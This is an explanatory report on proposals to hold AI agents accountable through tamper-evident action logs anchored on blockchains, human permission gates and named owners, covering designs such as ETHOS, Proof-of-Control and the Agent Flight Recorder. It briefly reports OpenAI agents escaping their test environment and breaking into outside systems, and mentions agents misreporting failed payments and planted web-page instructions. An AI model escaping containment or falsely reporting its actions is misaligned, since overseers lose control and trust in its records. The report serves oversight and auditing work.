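# Proposals to constrain AI agents with blockchain records, human permission and accountable owners

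## What do these proposals ask for, and why have they appeared?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as sending messages, running code, changing files or making payments. If a chatbot writes a foolish email, the user can discard the draft, but an agent with access to the mailbox may already have sent it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a shift from models that produce content to agents that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement, and that increasingly work as personal assistants and virtual coworkers.

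An agent needs access to do this work, and the easiest way to provide it is to let the agent use its owner's accounts. The agent can then do whatever the owner can do, because a bank or mail server receives the same login either way. So an error, or an instruction that a stranger has planted in a web page the agent reads, can affect anything the owner's permissions cover. The records an agent leaves are also hard to use afterwards. Operating systems log low-level events such as single file accesses, and *Right to History* (2026) argues that these logs cannot connect the events to what an agent was doing, or support approval by a person.

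Outsiders are in a worse position because the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent) usually keeps the log. A customer or an auditor has only the operator's word that it is complete. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) says that a dishonest operator, or an intruder in an honest operator's systems, can change or leave out entries without anyone noticing. Dembowski (2026), in *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that outsiders have no standard way to check that an operator enforced its rules before an action rather than after it. Both texts are individual drafts posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, which has not endorsed them.

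The proposals that address this problem include up to three requirements. The first is that agents leave action records, which state what an agent did, when, with which tool and under whose authority, on a ledger that nobody can alter without detection. The second is that some actions wait for a person's permission. A policy lists the sensitive operations, and a component called a permission gate holds each one until someone gives the required permission. The third is that every agent has an accountable person, a human being or legal entity that answers for it.

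These controls all sit outside the AI model. Much research on safe agents tries to shape the system's own behaviour, mainly through training, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that such measures may not be enough even where developers adopt them. A well-built gate blocks the same transfer whether the agent is well trained, badly trained or following a thief's instructions.

### Hashes, signatures and blockchains

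A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the input is a single word or a whole archive, and moving one comma in the input gives an entirely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Someone who has kept only a document's hash can therefore check, years later, whether a file they are given is the same document.

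A log becomes harder to alter when each entry contains the hash of the entry before. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 41. If they update that value, entry 41's own hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 42. But a party that holds the whole log can recompute every hash from entry 40 onwards and present a new chain that looks consistent. Detecting this requires a witness, a party outside the operator's control that keeps a copy of the log's latest hash and length.

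Digital signatures help show where an entry came from. The signer has two linked keys, which are very large numbers. The signer uses the private key, which stays secret, to produce a signature for one particular message, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this text, but not who that person was or whether a thief had copied the key. A credential provides some of this missing information. It is a signed statement, from an issuer the reader already trusts, that a key belongs to a certain company or agent, or that its holder may do certain things.

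A blockchain is a ledger kept in many copies, in which each block of entries contains the hash of the block before. Altering an entry and recomputing the chain on one machine achieves little, because the other machines still hold the old version. Anyone can read a public blockchain such as Bitcoin's, and anyone can write to it, usually for a fee. A permissioned blockchain belongs to a fixed group of organisations that decide who may take part, and the more likely those organisations are to collude, the weaker its protection against tampering. Storing data on a public blockchain is expensive and leaves it open for anyone to read, so many designs keep the records elsewhere and publish only a hash of them on the blockchain, which is called anchoring.

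Some blockchains also run smart contracts, programs stored on the ledger that carry out transactions when set conditions are met. A smart contract can, for example, block any payment above a limit. It can use only data on the ledger, so facts about the outside world have to come in through a service called an oracle, which people then have to trust.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a building firm has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, matches them with orders and pays them. The firm's policy treats any payment above €5,000 or to a new bank account as a sensitive operation. The agent receives an invoice for €18,400 from a timber supplier, with a note that the supplier has changed banks.

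The agent finds a matching order and prepares the transfer. The permission gate stops it and sends the finance manager a request with the amount, the order and both account numbers. The manager calls the supplier, learns that it has not changed banks, and refuses. The log records the attempted transfer, signed with the agent's key, and the refusal, signed with the manager's. That evening the firm writes the log's latest hash to a blockchain. The agent's credential lists the firm as its operator and the finance director as the person accountable for it.

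Each part addresses a problem that the others leave unsolved. If the firm had kept only the record, it could see how the money was lost but would not have prevented the loss. If it had a gate but no reliable record, a manager who approved the payment could later deny it, and whoever administers the log could help. If it had both but no name attached to the keys, it could prove to the supplier that a certain key approved the transfer, but the supplier still wouldn't know whom to pursue for the money.

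Erik P describes a similar sequence in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. When an agent requests a wire transfer, a checkpoint intercepts the request and verifies the agent's credential, configuration and scope of authority. It then either issues a token for that action or denies the request, and logs a receipt after the tool has run. Transfers above a threshold need stronger verification.

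In the building firm, the telephone call exposed the false invoice, and the ledger had no part in it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on blockchain payments between agents, states that "Blockchain does not make agents trustworthy." A blockchain cannot by itself determine whether a malicious web page manipulated an agent, whether a service the agent bought was worth anything, or whether an action stayed within an institution's mandate.

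### ETHOS

Chaffer, Goldston and Okusanya (2024) gave an early statement of the whole idea in December 2024, when they proposed the Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System (ETHOS). Their conceptual paper centres on a global blockchain registry of AI agents. Each agent's digital identity would include a unique number, the developer's name and location, the intended use, a summary of the algorithms and datasets, the countries where it runs, its performance logs and its audit results. The registry would sort agents into four tiers of risk. ETHOS would ban agents for mass surveillance, place those for medical diagnosis or financial management under strict oversight, require customer-service agents to meet disclosure and privacy rules, and rely on self-certification for personal assistants.

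The audit trail, the most ambitious part, would record every decision an agent makes, along with the input data, reasoning and output. Medical records are among the proposal's examples of input data. Smart contracts would compare incoming data with set benchmarks and could then move an agent to another tier, revoke its certificate or freeze its deployment. Oracles would supply the data, and validators would check it. Validators would first deposit some of the system's own token, which they would lose if they approved false data.

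Human permission is more limited here. Developers, regulators, auditors and ethicists would vote on whether to approve a high-risk agent through a decentralised autonomous organisation (a body that makes decisions by voting on a blockchain). The building firm's agent handles money, so it would presumably need this approval. Once approved, it could send the €18,400 without asking anyone. Chaffer and colleagues let the system escalate problems to human oversight, but they repeatedly describe reduced human intervention as an advantage.

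ETHOS holds developers and operators responsible first, and an agent's identity names its developer. But it also explores a limited legal status for highly autonomous agents, with compulsory insurance, under which liability would move from developers and operators to the AI system itself. It offers this for discussion, not for immediate use. The change would be close to the opposite of putting a person behind every agent, because a supplier who lost money would have a claim against the AI system and could recover about as much as the insurance covered.

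### Proof-of-Control

The most prominent current proposal comes from the Advanced AI Society, an industry association that Tricia Wang, a technology strategist, co-founded and leads. On 23 September 2026 the society introduced version 0.1 of a standard, Proof-of-Control, at an online event. The announcement, LF Decentralized Trust's *Who's Watching the Machines?* (2026), describes an openly published standard for proving that an agent stayed within its set limits. The proof would be generated while the agent acts, and it would point to "a known operator". Any later tampering would be detectable, and anyone could check the proof without special access. Buyers, insurers and regulators would all read it in the same way, whereas today each vendor has its own log format.

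The standard covers six domains: provenance, privacy, portability, authorization, identity and security. The announcement does not define them, and it includes no record format and no test that an agent could pass or fail. An earlier workshop page, Patchwork's *Proof of Control*, gives some idea of what the evidence might include. It lists proofs of identity, authorizations, signed statements of intent, receipts and payments, but leaves open what an agent must prove, to whom and in how much detail. A specification has to settle these questions, and the version number, 0.1, suggests that much of this work is still to come.

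Authorization in this sense does not require a person to approve each action. A signed rule that lets the agent pay known suppliers up to €5,000 also counts. Wang rejects human approval as the main safeguard, arguing that it cannot keep up with the volume of machine transactions. The accountable party, "a known operator", could be a company with no individual named.

Proof-of-Control is a lab hosted by LF Decentralized Trust, the part of the Linux Foundation devoted to blockchain, identity and related technology. According to LF Decentralized Trust's *Host Your Project With Us*, the proposer of a lab fills in a template and the lab stewards review it, while a project needs formal endorsement from the Technical Advisory Committee. Lab status therefore gives the work a neutral place to develop, but it doesn't mean the Linux Foundation has approved the design.

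### Who makes the case, and with what interest

Roberts (2026), in *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*, reports Wang's argument in *Fortune*. Wang says the public currently has to trust AI companies to contain their own agents, or trust an outside evaluator such as METR to watch them. She would prefer tools that no single party controls, which would make agents prove they are authorized and stop them from falsifying their own logs. The tools would rely partly on distributed ledgers and on zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about data without revealing the data. Roberts presents the proposal as a response to the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's.

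The society has an interest in the answer, since its purpose, according to Wang's biography on Patchwork's *Tricia Wang* page, is to promote companies' adoption of Proof-of-Control products. Roberts notes that it includes several blockchain figures, among them Chris Giancarlo, known as "Crypto Dad", who once headed the US derivatives regulator. DeFiance Daily's *Michael Casey on Building a Decentralized Future for AI* names Casey as the society's chairman. He was formerly chief content officer of the crypto news site CoinDesk, which also lists him as chairman of the Decentralized AI Society, a group with eight crypto projects as founding members. The Advanced AI Society also has support from outside the blockchain world, with the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the technology writer Clay Shirky on its advisory board.

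Investors make a broader case in *Agents are starting to operate real systems*, which Catalini, Crowley and colleagues wrote for a16z crypto, the crypto arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They say that non-human identities such as trading systems and fraud models already outnumber human employees in financial services by roughly 100 to 1, and that an agent still has no widely accepted way to show whom it represents. They propose "know your agent", named after the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. Signed credentials would link an agent to the party it acts for, its permissions and its reputation. Public ledgers would provide receipts that anyone can audit, and owners would set an agent's limits in smart contracts. Their firm invests in companies that would sell much of this, and the newsletter's disclaimer points to a list of the firm's investments.

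Their own figures show that the market is at an early stage. The x402 system, which agents use to make payments, handles about $1.6 million a month after they exclude artificial trading. Bloomberg had reported $24 million from the system's own data.

Smaller companies make similar arguments. OriginStamp, which sells blockchain timestamps, does so in *Closing the AI Agent Accountability Gap with Blockchain*. Identity Digital, an internet domain name company, complains in the Linux Foundation's *LF Decentralized Trust Announces 10 New Members* (2026) that nobody can consistently verify which organisation stands behind an agent, and recommends extending the domain name system with blockchain. The complaint may well be right, even though the company sells a solution. o1Labs' *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI* promotes cryptographic receipts for agents, but it is more persuasive than the rest because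 it concedes, against the company's commercial interest, that most workflows do not need them. Ordinary logs are enough when the operator is the only party that needs convincing.

The word "blockchain" can put off people who build AI. "AI people hate crypto people," Wang told Roberts, who thinks the dislike is understandable after years of crypto scams. This is one advocate's impression of the San Francisco Bay Area and isn't backed by a survey, but it may have affected how advocates present the idea. The September announcement of Proof-of-Control never uses the word "blockchain". Neither does the invitation to a panel on the standard, Advanced AI Society's *Open Source and the Future of Verifiable AI*, which uses the term "cryptographic verification" instead. The announcement doesn't show whether the society is being tactful or the standard can work without a blockchain.

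### Which proposals contain all three demands

Most proposals contain one or two of these constraints. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, anchors hashes of selected agent messages, tool calls and human approvals on a blockchain and keeps the sensitive content off it. This provides evidence that an approval took place, but Brömme says it does not prevent misbehaviour. *A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception-Reasoning-Action Pipelines* (2025) uses smart contracts on a permissioned blockchain, rather than people, to approve or reject an agent's actions before they happen. *Right to History* combines a tamper-evident log with a hold for human approval. It borrows the log from Certificate Transparency, the public logs of website certificates, which work without a blockchain.

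Other designs each address a single demand. TRACE, which joined the Linux Foundation in August 2026, covers the record. The hardware on which an agent runs attests to the software, policies and tools in use. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, OPAQUE, a vendor of confidential computing, developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft, so commercial interest in this field extends beyond crypto. The Agent Name Service covers identity. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* reported in November 2026 that the service links each agent to an internet domain that its operator owns, but does not specify what the agent may do. AI Frontiers published a milder version, a third-party registry of agent profiles that the other party to a deal may consult or ignore.

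The strictest idea of permission came from AI research. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes that an AI must get a person's approval before any consequential action. Pressing "Okay" would not be enough, because the person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks. The AI might first have to teach them the background, and even quiz them on it.

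A commercial product comes closest to combining all these constraints. ALEETH (2026), a company in Iowa, described it in a press release of 21 October. The software checks each action against signed authority before it runs, and can hold a suspect action until a person releases it. It writes a signed receipt to a hash-chained ledger and anchors the ledger through OpenTimestamps, a service that uses the Bitcoin blockchain.

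| Proposal | Action records | A person permits sensitive operations | Someone answers for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHOS (Chaffer and colleagues) | Every decision, on a blockchain | Only a vote to admit high-risk agents | Developer named; the agent itself might become liable |
| Proof-of-Control (LF Decentralized Trust) | Yes | Authorization, not necessarily by a person | "A known operator" |
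| Brömme | Selected events, anchored | Records approvals, does not hold actions | Records which person took part |
| *Right to History* | Yes, without a blockchain | Yes | Not its subject |
| TRACE (Infosecurity Magazine) | Yes, backed by hardware | No | No |
| Agent Name Service (It's FOSS) | Registrations only | No | Owner of the domain |
| Schulman (*Keeping Humans in the Loop*) | No | Yes, with proof of understanding | No |
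| ALEETH | Yes, anchored | Yes, for quarantined actions | Signed authority; no named person described |

The demands tend to come from different people. The strongest advocates of ledgers, Wang and the a16z crypto writers, think human approval cannot scale, while Schulman's proposal and *Right to History* require human approval but no blockchain.

ALEETH tested its combination on a small scale. On 2 October, an agent built on a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model had authority to read three pages. In each of 20 runs it also tried to post to a team's message channel and to send a delete request, and the software refused all 40 attempts. The next day the software refused all 40 attempts from a model about four times as large. The company wrote the script and ran it against a public test website. Nobody had signed any authority for the forbidden actions, so the software only had to refuse by default.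 The release reports no run in which an action waited for a person to decide whether to allow it, which is what the building firm needed when the €18,400 invoice came in.

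## How would a ledger record an agent's actions?

When the building firm's agent tried to send €18,400 to the wrong account, the log recorded the attempt in one entry and the manager's refusal in another. Turning such entries into evidence that an outsider can check takes several steps. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a system that carries out nearly all of these steps, and they built and tested a prototype. *Right to History* also comes with working software but publishes nothing on a blockchain. Brömme describes a similar design but reports no implementation.

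### From a tool call to a linked record

To move money, an AI model produces a request to use a tool, with details such as the amount and account number, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. The recorder belongs in that software, where it intercepts each request before it reaches the tool. The record of the request therefore doesn't depend on the agent's later account of what it did, but an agent that reaches the tool by another route leaves no record. *Right to History* gives up some of this protection because its agents run commands themselves and then report the results, and the software checks only that the report has the right format.

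The recorder next puts the request into a standard form, because programs can write the same payment in different ways. One might put the amount before the account number and another after it, or one might write 18400 and another 18400.00. The hashes would then be entirely different, and an honest record would look like a forgery. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with deterministic CBOR, a binary format with fixed rules for ordering fields and encoding numbers. Brömme suggests rules that do the same for JSON, a common text format, and points out that transcripts and screenshots need rules too, for instance on attachments and redactions.

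The Flight Recorder then hashes the entries, splitting each one into a payload and a record. The payload contains the full details, including the bank accounts, and the recorder stores it separately and can encrypt it. The record is short, has a fixed size, and contains a sequence number, the time, the name of the tool, the hash of the payload and the hash of the previous record. The later steps use only the records, so an outsider can check the records without seeing the payloads.

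The link to the previous record forms a hash chain. Record number *i* contains the value

prev(*i*) = H(record *i* − 1)

where H is the hash function, in this case SHA-256. Agents sometimes call several tools at once, and the recorder then has to put the calls in a single line. It can mark calls that ran together, so that nobody later assumes that number 41 led to number 42.

Brömme suggests signing each record as well, preferably with a key kept in hardware. The Flight Recorder prototype signs only the transaction that publishes a whole batch, but its designers recommend a separate signature for each human approval, tied to the action approved. Nobody could then attach the finance manager's approval of this transfer to another one.

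### From thousands of records to one hash

A hash chain has two weaknesses. Someone can alter the last record without breaking a link, because no record follows it. To check a record, a person who has only the latest hash must go through every record after it.

A Merkle tree deals with both. It combines many hashes into one by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains, which is called the root. For four records with hashes h1 to h4,

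root = H( H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4) )

and a change to any of the four records changes the root.

If the firm's agents carry out 20,000 actions in a day, the first round of pairing leaves 10,000 hashes and the second leaves 5,000. If a round has an odd number of hashes, the software can pair the leftover hash with a copy of itself. One hash remains after 15 rounds, because 14 rounds can combine at most 16,384 records and 15 can combine up to 32,768.

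The Flight Recorder also links each batch to the one before. If M(*t*) is the root of day *t*'s tree, the firm publishes

R(*t*) = H( M(*t*), R(*t* − 1) )

rather than M(*t*) itself. This guards against the loss of a whole day. If the firm deletes an embarrassing Tuesday, Wednesday's published value gives the deletion away, because it depends on Tuesday's. A smart contract of about 30 lines stores the value on the blockchain together with the sender's address, the number of the batch, the time and a pointer to the previous entry.

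The blockchain timestamp shows that the day's records existed by that time, but Brömme warns that it does not show when each action happened. If several agents publish separately, the order of their records on the blockchain may reflect fees and delays, so the order of events has to come from the recorder's own numbering.

*Right to History* stores records in a single Merkle tree that grows with every action, with no chain between records. The software can prove that a record is in the tree and that today's log begins with yesterday's, unchanged. Only someone who kept yesterday's root can use the second proof. The software can export signed roots for this, but the paper leaves publishing them to future work.

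### How an outsider checks one record

Imagine that the firm's insurer wants to confirm that the manager refused the transfer. The firm sends the payload, the short record, the record's position in the tree and 15 hashes. The insurer's software then does the following:

1. It hashes the payload and compares the result with the payload hash in the record.
2. It hashes the record, combines the result with the first of the 15 hashes and hashes the pair. It combines that result with the second hash, and continues until it has used all 15 and reached the root of the day's tree.
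3. It combines the root with the previous day's published value and hashes them.
4. It compares the result with the value that the firm published on the blockchain for that day, and checks that the entry points to the previous one.

At each level of the tree, the insurer needs only the hash next to the one it has just computed. Each hash is 32 bytes long, so the proof takes 480 bytes. The whole day's log would take about 10 megabytes at the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured. Doubling the number of actions adds only one hash to the proof, so a million actions a day would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

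If the firm had changed "refused" to "approved" after publishing, the 15 hashes would no longer produce the published value. If the insurer still has the files, it can run the check years later, even if the firm no longer exists.

The insurer needs the firm to supply the payload because the blockchain holds only 32 bytes for the whole day, and nobody can reconstruct a payload from them. If the firm has lost the payload or refuses to hand it over, the insurer can prove that a record existed but can't tell what was in it. The insurer also has to know which blockchain address belongs to the firm. The Flight Recorder leaves this to the operator, who publishes the address elsewhere, for example in a signed statement.

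### What it costs to publish

The Flight Recorder's contract is written for Ethereum, a public blockchain that measures computing work in units of gas. The sender pays a price per unit in gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency). Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchoring transactions to a test network, which used an average of 91,800 gas each. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* lists 21,000 gas for a plain payment and 22,100 for each write to a new storage slot, so storage probably accounts for most of the gas an anchor uses.

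On 26 November 2026 the median price on Ethereum's main chain was 0.062 gwei, according to CoinLab, and one ether cost about $1,692. At those prices an anchor cost

91,800 × 0.062 gwei = 5,692 gwei, or about $0.0096.

The firm could have published the day's 20,000 actions in one transaction for about a cent. Publishing each record in its own transaction would have cost about $193 for the day, or $70,000 over a year at the same rate.

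Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, has a minimum price of 0.005 gwei. At that price, one anchor would cost about $0.0008, and 20,000 separate ones about $15.50. These figures exclude any tip for faster handling and the charge that Base passes on for storing its data on the main chain. The storage charge is probably small, since BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum-Gebühren brechen ein* reports that Base paid the main chain only $368 on 2 November.

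The published cost estimates for the Flight Recorder assume a gas price of 30 gwei on the main chain and an ether price of $2,500. At those prices, an anchor costs $6.89 on the main chain and about $0.002 on a cheaper network, a 3,000-fold difference. At the November prices, the difference was about twelvefold, and the main chain was cheap enough for most firms.

A reading from earlier in 2026 on Etherscan's *Ethereum Gas Tracker* was even lower, at 0.039 gwei. iProUP's *Ethereum bate récord de operaciones, pero sus ingresos por tarifas se desploman* (2026) cites research that found a tenfold fall in the median transaction fee, from $0.35 to $0.035. BTC-ECHO attributes the low prices to network capacity growing faster than demand. But transactions may not stay cheap. BTC-ECHO also reports that fees jumped to $6.58 million on 29 October, compared with an average of about $380,000 a day in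 the third quarter, although the number of transactions barely rose.

The gas price matters little to a firm that publishes once a day. If it returned to 30 gwei with ether still at $1,692, the firm's daily anchor would cost $4.66, while publishing every record separately would cost about $93,000 a day.

### What can go wrong between two anchors

Suppose the firm publishes a root at 7 p.m. each day, and an intruder takes over the log server at 4 p.m. The intruder can change any record made since the previous evening and recompute the chain and the tree. At 7 p.m. the firm publishes a root for the false version, and every later check will succeed. The records of earlier days are safe because their roots are already on the blockchain. That day's records can be saved only if someone outside the server already has a copy.

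More frequent anchoring leaves the intruder less to rewrite. If the 20,000 actions come evenly through the day, the November prices give these figures:

| The firm publishes | Records open to rewriting | Main chain, per day | Base, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | Up to 20,000 | $0.01 | Less than $0.01 |
| Every hour | Up to about 830 | $0.23 | $0.02 |
| Every minute | Up to about 14 | $14 | $1.12 |
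| After every action | The latest one or few | $193 | $15.50 |

Real agents work in bursts, so a busy minute could expose far more than 14 records. Still, a firm seems to have little reason to publish once a day when it could publish every hour for 23 cents.

Even the last row leaves a gap between an action and its anchor, because the action goes ahead while the anchor waits for the next block. The main chain adds a block about every 12 seconds, and the firm's agents act every four seconds on average. Base has added a block every 0.2 seconds since 5 November 2026, so the gap there is much shorter. If the blockchain is unavailable, the Flight Recorder lets the agent continue, and the gap grows until the connection returns. An operator could also delay an anchor to hide something, so someone outside the firm has to check for late anchors.

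As a compromise, Brömme proposes that the operator immediately anchor important events, such as human approvals, data transfers and permission changes, and batch routine ones. If 50 of the firm's 20,000 daily actions were important, anchoring them individually on the main chain would have cost about 48 cents.

### How the designs performed

| | Bindschaedler and colleagues | *Right to History* | Brömme |
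|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Prototype, built and run | Working software, built and run | Description only |
| Blockchain | Test network, 100 transactions | None | Proposed |
| Computer | One Apple machine, 16 GB of memory | One desktop PC, 64 GB of memory | None |
| Actions | Mostly simulated, plus 38 real events | Simulated | None |
| Median time per action | 0.048 milliseconds | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds | Not measured |
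| Proof size | Not reported | 448 bytes at 10,000 records | Not measured |

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The Flight Recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds (millionths of a second) to record an action, compared with 20.3 for a plain text log, so recording 20,000 actions a day would take about one second of computing time. Closing a batch of 100 events could take about 30 milliseconds, because the software had to build the tree and sign a transaction. The test did not include the time the network needs to accept the transaction, but the agent would not have to wait for that.

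The 38 real events came from five runs of a coding agent. They added less delay than the simulated events, but they included no human approvals and no tasks passed from one agent to another. The parts of the record that matter most for permission and accountability have therefore been tested only in simulations.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten places. A hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing the last event both times. The Merkle tree caught those two as well. They then made a second, internally consistent version of the log, as a dishonest operator might do to show different histories to different people. Only comparison with the published roots exposed it, in all ten cases. The mathematics predicts these results, so they mainly show that the prototype has no obvious faults. They don't show how it would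 fare against an attacker who set out to defeat it, or how it compares with other ways of protecting a log.

*Right to History* reports about 400 actions a second, which would be ample for the firm. But each speed test started with an empty log and ran for five seconds, long enough for about 2,000 actions, so the reported speed applies to a log that is almost empty. This version of the software reloads all the stored hashes whenever it adds a record, so it slows down as the log grows. Producing one proof took 0.03 milliseconds with 10 records and 19 milliseconds with 10,000. Testing 100,000 records proved impractical, and the building firm would have that many after five days. The paper treats the slowdown as an engineering fault that better loading of the hashes would fix, which seems right, since other systems already run much larger Merkle trees.

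Another of its tests changed a stored record directly in the database, and the proof for that record then failed. The threat model excludes an attacker with full control of the computer, who could also rebuild the whole tree. The owner of a personal computer normally has that control, so a stranger has little reason to trust the log until someone else holds its roots.

### What to put in the record

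The choice of what to record affects storage, privacy and what an investigator can find out later. It has almost no effect on the blockchain fee, because a root is 32 bytes long however long the records beneath it are.

The Flight Recorder has eight fields. For the false invoice they might read as follows:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Intent | Pay €18,400 to the supplier's new account |
| Policy | Rule on new accounts, policy version 7: ask a person |
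| Human approval | Refused by the finance manager, with the time and the text of the request |
| Execution | Nothing ran |
| Effects | No money moved |
| Context | Hashes of the invoice and the order; live system, not a test |
| Code | Hashes of the agent's software and tools |
| Delegation | No other agent involved |

These fields make a log much easier to search. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check that had assessed a harmful action. A keyword search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned just the correct one. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the plain log was much cruder than a commercial audit system. The whole improvement came from the fields and appeared before the prototype had any hash chain or blockchain, so an ordinary log with the same fields would provide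 it too.

The fields also account for most of the extra storage. They increased each event from 272 to 476 bytes, and the chain and tree added another 36 bytes.

Inputs can take up far more space. If each action involved a 200-kilobyte document, the documents would take up 4 gigabytes a day, while their hashes would take up 640 kilobytes. A hash is enough if somebody else still has the document, because it shows whether their copy is the one the agent read. If nobody has it, an investigator cannot read the note that told the agent about the new bank account. For outputs, the Flight Recorder records what the tool returned, or the error it gave, rather than the agent's own description of the result, because an agent may report success after a payment has failed.

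The policy version matters because rules change. If the firm lowers its limit from €5,000 to €2,000 in March, an auditor checking a €3,000 payment from February needs to know which limit applied. The firm must also keep the text of the old policy, since the auditor could not learn the rule from a version number alone. Hashes of the agent's software similarly identify which version was running. But they don't cover an AI model that runs on another company's servers, and that company can change the model while the firm's own software stays the same.

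The hardest choice is whether to record the model's reasoning, the text that some models produce while they work out what to do. ETHOS would record it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models and versions, it may reveal private information or trade secrets, and some providers' contracts may prohibit customers from logging it. Without it, an investigator can see that the agent read the false invoice and asked to pay it, but has to guess whether the agent noticed the change of account and why it accepted the change. An operator could store the reasoning as an encrypted payload and publish only its hash. That would solve the storage problem, but it would still breach any contract that prohibits logging the reasoning.

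A ledger should also record refused requests. *Right to History* records an action that a person rejects, but not one that the software blocks because it lies outside the agent's permissions. In its test of 20 actions, the ledger recorded the 15 permitted ones but none of the five forbidden ones. The paper argues that its limits on activity already discourage repeated attempts, and it allows for an optional setting that would log blocked actions. The building firm would want to know if an agent had tried five times to open the payroll files, even if it never succeeded.

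Brömme would not anchor everything, citing cost, clutter and privacy. Cost is the weakest reason, because adding a record to a batch doesn't raise the fee. Clutter matters less when investigators can search by field. Privacy is a better reason to be selective, and it applies mainly to the payloads that the operator keeps on its own servers.

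## What does such a record prove, and what can it miss?

The insurer in the previous section compared hashes to confirm that the refusal on file was the one the firm had published that evening. This check exposes changes made after publication, but it can't show that the record was accurate when the firm published it, or that the firm recorded everything its agents did.

| What goes wrong | Does the anchored log reveal it? | What else could help |
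|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a record after anchoring | Yes | An unaltered copy, to recover the original |
| Someone alters a record before anchoring | No | An earlier copy outside the server |
| An action never reaches the log | No | A second record, such as the bank's |
| Compromised software writes a false record | No | A second record, or attested hardware |
| Nobody reads or understands a true record | No | Searchable fields, alerts and staff who respond |

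### Records that someone alters

If someone alters a record after it is anchored, its hash no longer matches the published root, but the mismatch doesn't reveal the original wording. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches it surveyed. It ranks logs from unprotected to append-only, then hash-chained, then signed. Even a signed log gives limited protection against the operator, who holds the key and can sign a rewritten log.

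If someone alters a record before the firm publishes the root, the altered record will match that root, and the blockchain will protect the false version as well as it would have protected the true one.

### How an operator could delete a day

Suppose the firm keeps a hash chain with one record a day and gives nobody else a copy of its hashes. In this example, the firm computes a toy hash by multiplying the previous hash by three, adding the day's number of payments and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts from zero.

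| Day | Payments | Original hash | Hash after the firm deletes Tuesday and rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Tuesday | 40 | 76 | No record |
| Wednesday | 25 | 53 | 61 |

If the firm deletes only Tuesday's record, Wednesday's record still contains Tuesday's hash, 76, where a checker expects Monday's hash, 12. But the firm can put 12 into Wednesday's record and calculate a new hash, 3 × 12 + 25 = 61. Every link now matches, and the firm can claim that the agent did not run on Tuesday. SHA-256 would not prevent this. It makes finding a different record with the same hash impractical, but the firm doesn't need one because it recalculates every later hash.

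Help Net Security's article *Halo-record* describes the same trick. It covers halo-record, an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan that keeps a hash-chained log of an agent's actions. Kuan's solution is an outside witness that stores the number of records and the final hash without seeing what the records contain. On Wednesday evening it would store "3 records, hash 53". A log with two records and a final hash of 61 would fail the comparison. If the log had grown by Friday, the witness would check that the third record still had the hash 53.

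The project's page, *halo-record*, claims that a chain the operator holds alone at least proves that nobody edited or reordered anything. Kuan made the same claim under the username brian_kuan in *Show HN*, a post on the technology forum Hacker News. A commenter asked why someone who holds the whole chain couldn't edit it and recompute the hashes. The commenter was right, because the firm could change Tuesday's 40 payments to 4, which gives hashes of 12, 40 and 45, and every link would match. Without an outside copy, the chain reveals only edits by people who can change part of the file but can't rebuild the rest.

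Someone still has to trust the witness to keep its numbers and not collude with the operator. A witness that a vendor runs itself won't convince a customer, so Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service. He told Help Net Security that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying out the software. On Hacker News he argued that customers would have to demand regular checkpoints and would then notice if one didn't arrive.

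### Actions that never reach the log

A witness can't detect an action that the agent's software never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the operator's own entries cannot reveal such an omission.

The building firm's claim that a manager approved every payment to a new account in March illustrates the proof. In one case, the agent made two such payments and a manager approved both. In the other, it also made a third, which nobody approved and the software never recorded. The log contains the same two records in both cases, with the same signatures and published hashes. An auditor who reads only the log must therefore give the same verdict in both, but the claim is true in the first case and false in the second, so the verdict will be wrong in one of them.

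An auditor can refute the claim that an agent made only approved payments by finding one payment that the bank confirms but that has no approval in a complete record of approvals. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved payment, wherever it occurred.

In an experiment that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues got a similar result for agent logs. They introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

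Numbering the entries in a record can expose some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents that involve several agents, places recorders on calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation of tasks. The agent cannot control the recorders, and each one numbers the events that pass through it. If entry 57 follows entry 55, an investigator knows that an entry is missing. But an action that doesn't pass through a recorder never gets a number, so the sequence shows no gap.

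### Comparing the log with someone else's

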